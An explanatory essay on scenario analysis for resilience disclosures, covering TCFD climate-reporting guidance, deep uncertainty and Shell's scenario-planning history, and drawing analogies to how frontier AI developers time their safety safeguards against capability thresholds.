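# Narrative and quantitative scenario analysis for disclosing resilience: climate reporting and AI safety plans

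## What does it mean to show that a plan is resilient when the future cannot be forecast?

Scenario analysis is a planning method in which an organisation works out how its strategy would fare in several futures, without first deciding which of them will happen. For decades organisations mostly used it privately. Climate reporting made part of it public, because investors wanted to know how a business would hold up if the climate, or climate policy, changed a great deal. A company that answers them publishes a resilience disclosure, which explains how its plan would perform under stated scenarios and why. Developers of advanced AI publish plans for keeping their systems safe, and those plans also depend on a future that nobody can predict with much confidence.

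The Financial Stability Board, an international body, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) on 4 December 2015, according to the TCFD's *Overview of Report and Implementation Guidance* (2017). Its job was to recommend what companies should tell investors about climate risk. One recommendation, restated in its *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020), calls on a company to describe how resilient its strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at 2°C or lower. On the projections that the TCFD cited in 2020, current national commitments would lead to warming of 2.7°C to 3.5°C by the end of the century. The recommendation is therefore awkward for an oil company, which has to explain how it would make money in a world that present policy does not lead to.

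A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its published safety framework is a set of rules with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One threshold might be the ability to guide someone without scientific training through making a pathogen. The safeguards might include filters on the model's answers and better protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. These take months to build, which the developer has if capability grows at the pace it expects. If growth is faster, the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the developer must either hold the model back or run it without the protection its own rules require.

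### Risk and deep uncertainty

Companies routinely cope with unknowns, but these two cases are harder, and a classic distinction helps explain why. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) observed that people use the word "risk" for two things that behave differently, one measurable and one not. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty", arguing that a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty at all.

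When people know the odds of a loss, they can pool enough separate risks to make their average result fairly predictable, even if they don't know who will lose. *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*, published by the economics library Econlib, gives the example of a quarry with a 75% chance of earning $1,000 in a year and a 25% chance of losing $1,000. Its expected earnings are 0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $1,000 = $500, although no single quarry ever earns $500. If 100 quarries face the same odds and pool their results, each can count on roughly that sum. The pooled average would fall within about $170 of $500 in about nineteen years out of twenty, provided that the quarries' results are independent of one another.

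The transition away from fossil fuels is happening only once, so the oil company has no record of earlier ones from which to estimate frequencies. Pooling risk with other producers does little good, because a carbon price that hits one will probably hit the others at about the same time. The AI developer is in much the same position.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, use the term deep uncertainty for situations of this sort. Their definition covers cases in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

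- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
- the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
- the value to put on the different outcomes.

All three apply to the oil company. Economists can disagree about the model, such as how fast drivers would give up petrol if its price rose, and about the probability that governments will keep their promises. A shareholder who plans to sell in five years may disagree with a pension fund about what counts as a good outcome, even if the two agree on everything else. With AI, the dispute over the model may be the most serious of the three. If AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI systems, each advance could speed up the next, and a trend line fitted to past years would then be the wrong model.

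Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty more broadly than Knight defined uncertainty. Knight asked whether a quantity can be measured, and they also count disagreement about it. This matters for disclosure because a developer's staff may confidently estimate how capable their next model will be, but if outside experts are equally confident in a different estimate, a reader of the safety plan still faces deep uncertainty.

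Lempert and colleagues accept that assigning probabilities to outcomes and choosing the plan with the best average works for many short-term problems, where there is solid ground for the probabilities. They think it fails for the long term, because experts underestimate how often they will be surprised and no one has a way of knowing the likelihood of a radical invention or a political upheaval. They cite 74 commentators whom the American Press Association asked in 1893 to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another expected three hours to count as a long day's work. Some of the guesses were good, but a reader in 1893 could not have known which.

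Their other argument seems stronger when companies report on themselves. They point out that people with a stake in a decision tend to choose probabilities that favour their existing position. A company that reports a single probability-weighted result has chosen the weights, and an investor who sees only that average cannot undo the choice. If the company reports a separate result for each future, readers can apply their own weights.

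The RAND study addressed horizons of several decades to a century. An AI developer often plans only one to three years ahead and has recent trend data, so the case against using probabilities at all is weaker. The developer's uncertainty is deep mainly because informed people disagree about how to model what will happen, and less because the date is remote.

### What a scenario is, and what it is not

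The TCFD defines a scenario as a plausible but hypothetical path of development that leads to a particular outcome. A company that names only an outcome, such as 2°C of warming, has not described a scenario, because many paths lead to that outcome. The range of 2°C emissions pathways that the TCFD reproduces in its guidance comes from a set of 408 scenarios.

A scenario can be plausible without being probable. Lempert and colleagues require a scenario to be self-consistent. Some participants may find it exceedingly unlikely, but none should be able to prove it impossible. The gap between 2°C and the projected 2.7°C to 3.5°C is therefore no objection to the oil company's exercise, because nobody is claiming that the 2°C world will arrive.

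The TCFD's *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017) distinguishes scenario analysis from three techniques that companies already knew. The invented examples below all concern the oil company.

| Technique | What it yields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Often a single most probable trend, drawn from past and present data | Oil demand will peak in 2032 |
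| Sensitivity analysis | The effect of one variable on the result | Each $10 off the oil price cuts yearly profit by $400 million |
| Value at risk | The loss a portfolio might suffer within a set period, at a set probability | There is a 5% chance of losing more than $2 billion next year |
| Scenario analysis | The plan's performance along a whole path | If governments act late and abruptly, two fields close early and the dividend falls |

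Forecasting and value at risk both rely on probabilities. The 5% in the third row is only as reliable as the distribution behind it, and under deep uncertainty the parties do not agree on a distribution. Sensitivity analysis needs no probabilities, but it changes one variable at a time, while in the world the variables move together. An analyst who triples the carbon price but holds oil demand fixed has calculated a company's profits in a world that could hardly exist. The TCFD requires a scenario to have a strong internal logic, in which each action has a reaction, so a scenario with a higher carbon price has to describe how drivers, carmakers and rival producers respond.

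The techniques do mix in practice. The TCFD itself encourages companies to disclose how sensitive their scenario results are to key assumptions. In its *References for Strategy* (2022), it asks for the direction or range of possible effects on such things as revenue, capital spending and research budgets. But it does not want a financial forecast, because it says scenario analysis is not a suitable way to make one.

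### The same future in words and in numbers

A narrative scenario (also a "storyline") describes the path as a causal story, with few numbers or none. A quantitative scenario gives the drivers and outcomes as figures, usually from a model. The TCFD's position is that a company should openly choose where its scenarios fall between the two. Many fall in between, such as a story with a few figures or a statement of direction like "revenue from fuels falls after 2035".

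Here is one invented future told as a story:

> Governments spend the 2020s promising emissions cuts and postponing the laws needed to achieve them. In the early 2030s, after several years of bad harvests, the largest economies impose a steep carbon price at almost the same time. Carmakers drop petrol models. Producers with cheap oil pump faster to sell what they can while there is still a market, and the oil price collapses just as other companies finish paying for expensive new fields. Warming stays close to 2°C.

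And here it is in figures, equally invented:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price ($ per tonne) | 10 | 10 | 120 | 180 |
| Oil demand (million barrels a day) | 100 | 102 | 80 | 55 |
| Oil price ($ per barrel) | 70 | 75 | 45 | 35 |
| Profit per barrel, field costing $50 | 20 | 25 | −5 | −15 |

The table shows that a field with costs of $50 a barrel is losing money by 2035, which a reader could not determine from the story. The story explains why the price fell and that low-cost producers made the fall worse. A reader who thinks those producers would hold back output instead can see at once which step to challenge, whereas the same assumption is harder to spot in the third row of the table.

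The TCFD calls paths like this one, where policy comes late and then abruptly, "disorderly". It warns that most global climate scenarios assume a smoother transition. On an orderly path to the same 2°C, the company might have run its expensive fields down over twenty years and lost little. An oil company that tested itself only against an orderly path could honestly report that its strategy survives a 2°C world, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it would survive a disorderly path too.

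### Resistance, recovery and robustness

The TCFD's 2017 definition of resilience is the ability of a strategy to tolerate disruption, or adapt to change and uncertainty, and to "remain effective under most situations and conditions". Because the definition says "most", a resilient strategy need not work in every case. A plan can have one of these three abilities without the others.

Resistance is the capacity to take a shock and keep working as before. An oil company has it if its fields still make money when oil sells for $35 a barrel. An AI developer has it if its safeguards hold against a model somewhat more capable than the one they were built for.

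Recovery is the ability to return to working order after a shock has done damage. The oil company sells assets, cuts its dividend and is profitable again in three years. The developer finds that users have broken through a filter, withdraws the model and restores it once the filter is fixed. Recovery helps less when the damage is permanent. A developer cannot retrieve stolen weights the way a company can rebuild its earnings, so a safety plan probably has to rely more on the other two parts than a business strategy does.

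Robustness is the capacity to do acceptably well across many different futures, and it is the hardest part of resilience to judge from a single case. Suppose that a developer's best model must double twice on some measure of capability before it reaches a threshold, and that the safeguards take six months to build. (Real thresholds seldom translate so neatly into one measure.) The measure might double every seven, four or two months. The developer can start building the safeguards now, or save money by waiting until the first doubling has happened.

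| Doubling time | Threshold reached | Safeguards if work starts now | Safeguards if work waits for the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | month 14 | ready 8 months early | ready 1 month early |
| 4 months | month 8 | ready 2 months early | ready 2 months late |
| 2 months | month 4 | ready 2 months late | ready 4 months late |

Waiting works in only one of the three scenarios, the one where capability doubles every seven months. If that is the developer's forecast, waiting looks like the sensible plan because it is cheaper, and a disclosure that covered only the forecast would not show that waiting fails in the other two scenarios. Starting now is more robust, though it still fails if capability doubles every two months.

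How much that failure matters depends on the standard. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios. By that comparison, and leaving cost aside, starting early does better than waiting in every row. But if the standard is whether the safeguard arrives on time, a two-month delay is still a failure, even if waiting would have delayed it longer.

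The developer could add a rule that no model past the threshold goes into use until the safeguards are ready. The plan would then hold on paper in every row of the table, including the last. Whether it would hold in practice depends on whether the company keeps to its rule for two months while a competitor does not, which the table doesn't show. Readers would also need a narrative that explains who would press the company to release the model, who inside it could refuse, and what would be lost by refusing.

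## What did the TCFD ask for, and why did it put the story before the numbers?

The TCFD's recommendation on resilience specifies only one scenario, "a 2°C or lower scenario". The company decides how many others to add, how far ahead to look, and whether to report in words or figures. The task force published a technical supplement alongside the recommendation in 2017 and a much longer guidance document in 2020. Both advise starting with a story, for somewhat different reasons.

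The request covers only material information, meaning information important enough to affect an investor's decisions, and the TCFD left companies to judge materiality by the rules they already follow. But it said that companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue in four non-financial groups of industries should consider publishing the information even if they judge it immaterial.

### The scenario that every company shares

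A reference scenario is a common scenario that every reporting company has to include. According to the TCFD's *Implementing the Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2021), the "2°C or lower" scenario is an "anchor point" for all organisations, because it matches international climate agreements.

The anchor matters most for comparison. If each company chose all its own futures, an investor looking at two oil producers could not tell whether one had reported better results because its strategy was better or because it had imagined a kinder world. A company could also leave out the future that would hurt it most, which for an oil producer is probably one of strict climate policy. (Readers of the 2020 guidance should know that the TCFD uses "reference scenario" there for something close to the opposite: a "business as usual" baseline that serves as a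 yardstick for the other scenarios.)

Still, results from two 2°C scenarios are only loosely comparable, because hundreds of different paths lead to 2°C. The TCFD notes that scenarios with ambitious temperature targets often assume that people will later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Suppose one oil producer uses such a scenario, in which the world still burns 80 million barrels of oil a day in 2040, while its rival uses one without carbon removal, in which demand falls to 55 million. Both can truthfully report results "under a 2°C scenario", but the first will look more resilient even if the two companies are identical.

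The TCFD conceded in 2017 that comparing companies directly would be "a very real challenge", and it hoped that transparency about how each company reached its results would help. When some investors later asked for more comparable scenarios, the TCFD replied that companies must tailor scenarios to their own circumstances and should for now concentrate on explaining their process, assumptions and outcomes. Investors therefore have to do some of the comparison themselves. An AI developer looking for a counterpart to the 2°C scenario would meet the same difficulty, because a shared level of capability would not specify how quickly the world reaches it.

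The phrase "or lower" also gives companies some choice. In 2020 the TCFD suggested that they consider a 1.5°C scenario, which would usually be harsher on an oil company, and it thought the exercise useful whether or not the world could still meet that target. Two companies can therefore both satisfy the recommendation with tests of different severity.

A 2°C scenario does not test every risk either. Climate reporting distinguishes transition risk, which is the danger of losses as policy, technology and markets move away from fossil fuels, from physical risk, which is the danger of losses from floods, heat and other climate effects. The TCFD points out that transition risk tends to rise with a stricter temperature target, while physical risk tends to rise with the temperature. In a 4°C world, a refinery on a low coast might face little transition risk but be flooded by rising seas. The full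 recommendation therefore also includes scenarios with greater physical risk, where they are relevant to the company.

### Six steps and five qualities

The 2017 supplement sets out a process that a company can repeat each time it plans. A TCFD summary on its Knowledge Hub, a website for companies that use the recommendations, lists the steps in this order:

1. Put governance in place, by making scenario analysis part of ordinary planning and giving a board committee oversight of it.
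2. Assess which climate risks are material now or could become so.
3. Define a range of scenarios.
4. Evaluate the effects on the business in each scenario, such as changes in costs, revenue and supply.
5. Identify realistic responses, such as selling assets or investing in a new technology.
6. Document the process and disclose the inputs, assumptions, methods, results and possible responses.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. An oil company that stops after the fourth can report that late climate policy would close two of its fields, but it has not said how it would respond. The TCFD later complained that many companies were "telling half a story". Some published their risks without a strategy to deal with them, and others published a climate strategy without the scenarios behind it.

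For the third step, the TCFD gives five qualities that a scenario should have, citing a 2001 World Bank paper by J.N. Maack.

- **Plausible.** The events could happen, and a reader can believe the account of how and why they did.
- **Distinctive.** Each scenario combines the main factors differently. Three scenarios with carbon prices of $40, $50 and $60 and nothing else changed would fail this test.
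- **Consistent.** The parts fit together.
- **Relevant.** The scenario tells the company something about its strategy or finances.
- **Challenging.** It questions what managers take for granted.

It is hard to make a scenario both plausible and challenging, because the one that would challenge managers most is often the one they find hardest to believe. The TCFD addresses this in its consistency criterion, under which a scenario should not completely overturn the evidence of current trends unless a logical explanation of the break is a central part of it. A writer therefore has to supply a cause for a sudden change but not for a continuing trend. This seems a fair way to keep out fantasies, but it favors smooth scenarios, even though past trends may be a poor guide under deep uncertainty.

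### The choices behind a result

A reader cannot judge a scenario result without knowing its inputs. The TCFD sorts these inputs into three categories and encourages companies to disclose as many of them as possible.

| Kind of choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Discount rate, economic growth, population |
| Assumptions | Timing of new policy, spread of new technology, commodity prices |
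| Analytical choices | Which scenarios, which years, which models and data, words or figures |

The discount rate, which companies use to convert future money into today's money, can greatly change the size of a reported loss. Suppose the oil company expects to lose $1 billion in twenty years, when a field closes early. The present value of that loss is $1 billion divided by (1 + r)²⁰, where r is the discount rate. At 3% the loss comes to about $554 million today, and at 10% to about $149 million. The field, the policy and the climate are the same in both calculations, but a reader who sees only the final figures might think that a company using 3% faces nearly four times the danger of one using 10%.

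The line between parameters and assumptions is blurry. The TCFD lists commodity prices as an assumption in one place and calls input prices a parameter in another, and its longest list of examples puts parameters and assumptions in a single column. The labels matter little as long as the company discloses the choices it made. The task force wanted readers to see the path as well as the outcome, including why a scenario ends where it does. It was therefore asking for a story even from companies that report mostly in figures.

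### Why the story comes first

Shell has used scenarios in its planning since the early 1970s, but applying them to climate was fairly new for most businesses in 2017. The TCFD therefore described an approach that companies could develop with experience. Beginners might start with qualitative storylines, companies with some experience could add figures to illustrate the paths, and those with more experience could use external or in-house data sets and models. It said companies that expected climate change to affect them significantly should consider at least some quantitative analysis. This suggests that the story came first largely because it was the easiest place to begin.

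The 2020 guidance gives a stronger reason, which also applies to experienced companies. It advises, "Do not rush to quantification", because of how the TCFD thinks a scenario is built.

A company begins with a focal question that bears on a decision, such as whether to invest in an expensive oil field that would produce until 2050. It then looks for driving forces, the outside factors that will shape the answer over a long period. The TCFD suggests considering social, technological, economic, environmental and political forces. The forces that matter most and are least certain become the themes of the scenarios. Finally, the company works out each scenario's logic, or what causes what, and writes a storyline from the present to the end point.

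A model starts from the drivers, constraints, assumptions and logic in the narrative and expresses the relationships mathematically. If the narrative includes the claim that low-cost producers will pump faster when they expect demand to fall, the model can estimate how much faster. If nobody has thought about those producers, the model will probably use a default assumption about their behaviour, and the company may never notice. The TCFD worries that companies in a hurry will develop complex quantitative scenarios, mostly with outside help, before they have worked out the narrative that should frame them. The company then has a result based on a consultant's reasoning instead of its own.

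Staff time is another reason to write the narrative first. One large multinational told the TCFD that two full-time staff spent one to three months designing and writing its narratives, then another two to twelve months putting figures on parts of them. Fixing a mistake in the storyline takes much less work before the quantitative stage begins.

Narratives also reach people who would not read a model's output. In an account written for the 2020 guidance, the property group Lendlease describes making a short video for each of four warming scenarios and showing them at workshops for more than 200 senior leaders. The company says the leaders then identified risks and opportunities in their own parts of the business, and scenario analysis became part of its planning. Lendlease is praising its own project, so its account is weak evidence that the videos improved any decision. The example does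 show that "narrative first" in practice means putting the story before the company's own numbers, since Lendlease based its stories on data from published scenarios.

### When a figure is "too precise"

The TCFD accepts that climate models are useful for describing the wider world in which a company may have to operate. It cautions that at finer scales, such as one industry or one company, models may be "too precise" and add layers of assumptions. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk gives an example in the same document. Its managers want to know the physical risks at individual sites, but the company was relying on global climate models, which are easy to obtain but give only a rough estimate for a region.

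Financial figures have the same weakness. Suppose a model puts an oil field's profit in 2040 at $1.27 billion, from 100 million barrels that cost $50 each to produce and sell for $62.70. If the oil price turns out $10 lower, the profit is $0.27 billion. Reporting the first figure to two decimal places suggests more confidence about the 2040 oil price than anyone could have.

Yet the TCFD also calls quantification "a necessary goal in a mature process", because companies need figures to manage their strategy and investors expect them. Its list of common faults in disclosures includes both a lack of quantitative information and figures published without the context needed to interpret them.

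The story comes first partly because the TCFD recommends that companies start with a qualitative analysis, then indicate direction or order of magnitude, and build detailed models only once they understand the effects and have the data. "Our fuel revenue falls by somewhere between a third and a half" is a quantitative statement, and far more defensible than $1.27 billion.

The rest of the answer lies in how far ahead the figure refers to. The TCFD expects precision to grow as the date approaches:

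| Time from the present | What the company can estimate |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | Broad financial paths |
| 5 to 10 years | Relative shifts in capital spending |
| 2 to 5 years | Returns on specific planned responses |
| 0 to 2 years | Effects on current revenue, costs, budgets and asset values |

This table reflects the difference between a scenario and a plan. A scenario is hypothetical, so a company can use it to judge only whether things would get better or worse, and whether by a little or a lot. The company can produce more precise figures once it has decided what to do, because it then has budgets and projects to cost.

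This reconciles most, but not all, of the advice. Investors who ask whether a strategy is resilient are mainly asking about the top rows, where the figures are weakest and the pressure for numbers will be strongest. The TCFD also sets no deadline for moving past the beginner stage, so a company with something to hide could keep describing itself as a beginner.

### How many scenarios, and how smooth

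The 2017 recommendation asks for more than one scenario but doesn't specify how many. The TCFD observed in 2020 that beginners often use two, usually at opposite ends of the temperature range, and that managers then tend to read one as good for the company and the other as bad. With three scenarios, people treat the middle one as the probable future and build the others as high and low versions of it, which brings back the single forecast that scenario analysis was meant to replace.

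The TCFD therefore advises a mature company to use three or four diverse scenarios, and says four may avoid both faults while staying manageable. One way to reach four is to cross two uncertainties, such as early or late climate policy and cheap or expensive batteries, which leaves no middle scenario. But on the page after this warning, Novo Nordisk explains that it chose two extremes, with warming of 0.9 to 2.3°C and 3.2 to 4.5°C by 2100, and a third scenario between them.

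Companies also need the right type of scenario. An exploratory scenario asks what might happen to the company. A normative scenario starts from a future the company wants, such as net-zero emissions in 2050, and works back to the steps that would achieve it. The TCFD built its recommendation around the exploratory type. If a company answers the resilience question with its own net-zero plan, investors still don't know how it would fare if the world took a different path.

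Even a diverse set of scenarios can miss the danger if every path in it is orderly. The TCFD lists late policy, uncoordinated laws, sudden changes in technology and abrupt shifts in markets as sources of disorder. For late policy, it cites a scenario from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors. The climate itself can also become disorderly if warming passes a tipping point, beyond which a small further change has large and perhaps irreversible effects.

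The TCFD's Knowledge Hub adds that the best-known public scenarios, from the International Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, have assumptions and biases and do not cover every possible future. Anyone who wants a more disruptive scenario needs to take these limits into account.

The TCFD's 2017 recommendation does not mention disorderly pathways, so a company can meet it with smooth ones alone. The 2020 guidance only encourages companies to consider disorderly pathways, and it suggests that newcomers start from global scenarios and modify them as they gain experience. This is reasonable advice for learning the method, but it means the least experienced companies may publish the gentlest tests. Readers will know this only if those companies also disclose the shape of the pathways they used.

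### Working back from failure

An ordinary stress test applies an unfavourable scenario and checks whether the company has enough money to survive it. A company that chooses its own scenario has an obvious motive to make it lenient. In a reverse stress test, the company assumes that its business model has failed and looks for the conditions that would cause this. The TCFD recommends the technique for finding the outer limits of the financial effects.

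Suppose that an oil company produces 100 million barrels a year from a cheap field at $30 a barrel and another 100 million from an expensive field at $50. It owes $1.5 billion a year in interest. With both fields running, its yearly profit before interest, in millions of dollars, is

100 × (P − 30) + 100 × (P − 50) = 200P − 8,000,

where P is the oil price. This covers the interest only if P is at least $47.50. The company could close the expensive field once it starts losing money, which leaves 100 × (P − 30), and it could then survive down to $45. Below that price it cannot pay its lenders, whatever it does with the two fields.

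The main attraction of this calculation under deep uncertainty is that it needs no probability for any oil price. Readers can compare the $45 breaking point with their own expectations. In the invented late-policy scenario, oil sells for $45 in 2035 and $35 in 2040, so the company only just pays its interest in 2035 and falls $1 billion short in 2040. But the arithmetic doesn't show what would hold the price so low for so long, or what warning the company would have. Readers need a causal story to judge whether the price could fall to the breaking point.

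Companies get warning from signposts, which are observable indicators of which scenario the world is moving toward. The TCFD's examples of signposts that companies use include carbon prices in a particular country, the cost of renewable energy, the uptake of electric vehicles and the frequency of storms. It wants the information to be easy to obtain, affordable and reliable, and companies to review it regularly. Companies should also be able to tell from a signpost when a different strategy is becoming worth adopting.

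Choosing a good indicator to watch is hard. In the late-policy scenario, the carbon price is $10 a tonne in 2025 and still $10 in 2030. A company watching that price would learn by 2030 that the world had left the orderly path, but not whether governments were about to act abruptly or would never act, because the price would be the same in both cases until it jumped. Draft laws or public anger after bad harvests might give earlier notice, though they are harder to measure. A company that writes the story first is more likely to think of these signs, because the story includes the events that come before the jump.

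Scenarios themselves go out of date, and the TCFD reports that companies refresh them at intervals ranging from one year to three or four.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The TCFD's 2020 guidance lists what a company might consider publishing about its scenarios and strategy. The company might disclose each scenario's narrative, time horizon and end point, and explain why it believes the scenarios together cover its plausible risks. It might name the main drivers, inputs and constraints, state the assumptions behind each path, and say whether it developed the scenarios itself. It might also explain which strategic options it considered, which it chose, their financial implications, what remains uncertain and which signposts it is watching.

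The list also includes how resilient managers believe the strategy to be. The word "believe" is accurate, since the TCFD sets no pass mark. The central claim in a resilience disclosure is therefore the managers' opinion of their own plan, and the other items are there so that readers can disagree with it.

In a 2019 TCFD survey, 46% of 180 companies that prepare disclosures said it was difficult to reveal their scenario assumptions because these included confidential business information. The task force told companies to ask "What should we withhold?" instead of what they were required to report. It said that before withholding something, they should consider whether secrecy brings a real competitive advantage and whether publication would cause an economic loss, and that in doubtful cases they should publish. It noted that drug companies disclose which products they are developing, at what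 stage and for how large a market, and withhold only the patent formulations.

The TCFD supports this by arguing that climate risk affects whole economies, so the way a company manages it may not be much of a competitive advantage. That is persuasive for risks that all companies share, such as a new carbon tax, but less so for an oil producer's price assumptions, which a rival could use to work out how much the producer would bid for a field. Publishing a price range might be a sensible compromise. The task force acknowledges that its argument may not apply to climate-related opportunities.

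The other objection was that investors might sue if the future turned out differently from a company's scenario. The TCFD answers that most laws contain "safe harbor" provisions, which protect forward-looking statements if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome differ. The United States has had such a law since 1995. The task force therefore considers significant legal risk unlikely for companies whose disclosures are accurate and not misleading, and it cites a study that found little or no evidence of such risk in voluntary reporting. However, few companies disclosed their resilience at the time, so there were few such disclosures to sue over.

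The reassurance is also little help to a company that has left out its worst scenario, since an omission can mislead too. The TCFD advises companies to put scenario disclosures through the same kind of internal checks as financial reports, with review by the board and its audit committee. Checkers can trace a modelled figure back to its inputs, but for a narrative they have to ask whether each cause would produce the effect described, and whether somebody removed an uncomfortable step before publication.

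## Do scenario stories improve decisions?

The advice to write the story before the numbers comes from a business tradition that owes much of its reputation to Royal Dutch Shell. The TCFD credits Shell with establishing scenario analysis in business and cites a 1992 article on the company's planning by Paul Schoemaker and Kees van der Heijden. Van der Heijden had taken over Shell's scenario team in 1988. People who worked at Shell, and historians who have since read the papers, accept only part of the popular account, in which Shell's planners imagined an oil crisis before it happened and the company came through the 1973 shock better than its rivals.

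### From nuclear war to oil

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces corporate scenarios back to military work like that of Herman Kahn, an American defence strategist notorious for arguing that a country could survive a thermonuclear war. By the mid-1960s Kahn had widened his interests to economic and social questions, and his Hudson Institute later offered scenarios to large companies. It argued that forecasts extended recent trends and so could not allow for a break in them. Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based partly on the papers of the Shell planner Pierre Wack.

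Shell began two planning experiments in 1965. The first, Unified Planning Machinery, set out the company's activity six years ahead, from the oil well to the petrol station. For the second, Shell told an executive named Ted Newland to think about the future. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, report that the company shut down the first system in the early 1970s because it got too much wrong, while Newland's work continued. His study of the year 2000 estimated that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then, and he doubted that the industry could supply them without political conflict.

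Wack was an economist at Shell's French subsidiary who had met Kahn. Nobody in the French business could predict whether natural gas would be plentiful or whether France would relax its rules on oil imports, so Wack's first scenarios covered the four possible combinations. In *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Wack (1985) judged them nearly useless. They only restated what managers already knew was uncertain, and each suggested an obvious strategy that conflicted with the others.

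Wack moved to London in 1971 and helped to write four scenarios for the whole company. Top managers again found them reasonable but could not use them. Wack did not think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $50 million on drilling in a place that might hold no oil. But for drilling decisions they had geological theory and comparisons with similar rock to guide them, and the scenarios offered nothing equivalent.

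### Rain that has already fallen

Wack's answer was to look for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose effects are still to come. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who has observed the rain and understands how rivers work can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

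Demand for oil was growing fast and only a few countries could meet it, so Wack's team asked what each of them would want. Iran's oil reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, because the industry would be pumping more than it found. Under every one of the 1971 scenarios, Iran's interest would therefore shift from selling more oil to selling it at a higher price. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but more income than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some in the ground. The planners found no country with both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a good reason to raise output as quickly as the oil companies' plans required.

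This seems to be the most valuable part of Shell's method. A trend line fitted to the 1960s could not have shown it, because producers had been raising output throughout. The planners found it by asking about motives, as a storyteller must. AI also has predetermined elements. For example, a data centre under construction today will supply computing power in two years, whatever anyone believes about the pace of progress.

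The risk is that planners label too many things predetermined. In January 1976, Shell's planners expected nuclear plants to supply nearly half of electricity by 1990. In June 1978, they concluded that nuclear power could not expand much because the plants took too long to build. They should have treated the long construction times as predetermined, and some colleagues had pointed these out as early as 1971.

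### Changing the managers' picture

In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. The A family began with a disruption of oil supply around 1975 and followed three responses to it: markets solve the problem, governments step in, or nobody solves it. The B family assumed there would somehow be enough oil, and was meant mainly to undermine that belief. One B scenario balanced supply and demand only by assuming ten years of low growth, which was hard to believe at the start of a boom and unacceptable to any government.

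Wack's audience liked the presentation, but over the following months he was shocked to find that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. He concluded that he had misunderstood his job. He argued that every manager has a mental model of the business, built from experience, and considers only the choices that make sense within it. He called this model the manager's "microcosm". On this view, even a good planning document has no effect unless it changes the microcosm.

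In its 1973 scenarios, Shell therefore bluntly told its exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and its refiners and marketers to prepare for slow growth. To answer optimists, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came five or fifteen years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. The embargo and price rises came that October.

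### How much did Shell see coming?

Shell (2013), a book celebrating forty years of the company's scenarios, lists "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success" among its case studies, but the dated documents suggest a more modest success. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team for more than five years, reviews them in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. In January 1971, Shell's planners did not expect oil to go above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985. Two years later, the highest price in any of their scenarios was $6.15. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that events bore him out. He is recalling his own guess about fifty years later, but the Shell figures do not depend on his memory.

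*How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) states that one of Shell's early scenarios anticipated the tripling of the oil price. This is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of $6.15. In Wack's account, a 1971 scenario included a tripling of the tax that producing governments took on each barrel, which is only part of the price.

Wack also wrote that by 1973 the planners regarded the disruption as certain. Yet in a May 1973 paper that urged governments to pay attention, they called their own crisis scenario "an extreme assumption". They may have softened the language for readers outside the company. Wack, writing twelve years later, may also have remembered more certainty than he had felt.

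Shell's planners were right about the direction and the producers' motives, but they missed the date by about two years and greatly underestimated the price. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments of coming shortages. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed nearly every surviving veteran of the scenario team and concluded that there are "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. Because they admire the method, this conclusion is more credible than their praise.

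### What did Shell do with the warning?

Scenarios may have benefits besides foresight. Shell might have reacted faster or chosen better investments than its rivals, even if they all saw the same warning signs. Scenarios would deserve the credit only if Shell acted differently because of them and gained by it.

The usual example is Shell's refining business. Wack's team had worked out that power stations could switch from heavy fuel oil to coal or nuclear power, but cars had no such substitute. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* credits the scenarios with helping a refinery coordinator, Jan Choufoer, win support for "cracking" plants, which turn heavy fuels into light ones. It says that large profits followed. The link between the analysis and the decision is plausible, but the account is a short retelling and doesn't compare Shell with companies that had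 no scenarios.

But the same premise of expensive oil also led Shell to invest in nuclear power. In 1973 it bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which made high-temperature reactors. It sold its share back in 1981, having decided that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jimmy Davidson, who ran group planning when the scenarios began, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Anyone who credits the scenarios with the refineries should probably also blame them for the reactor investment.

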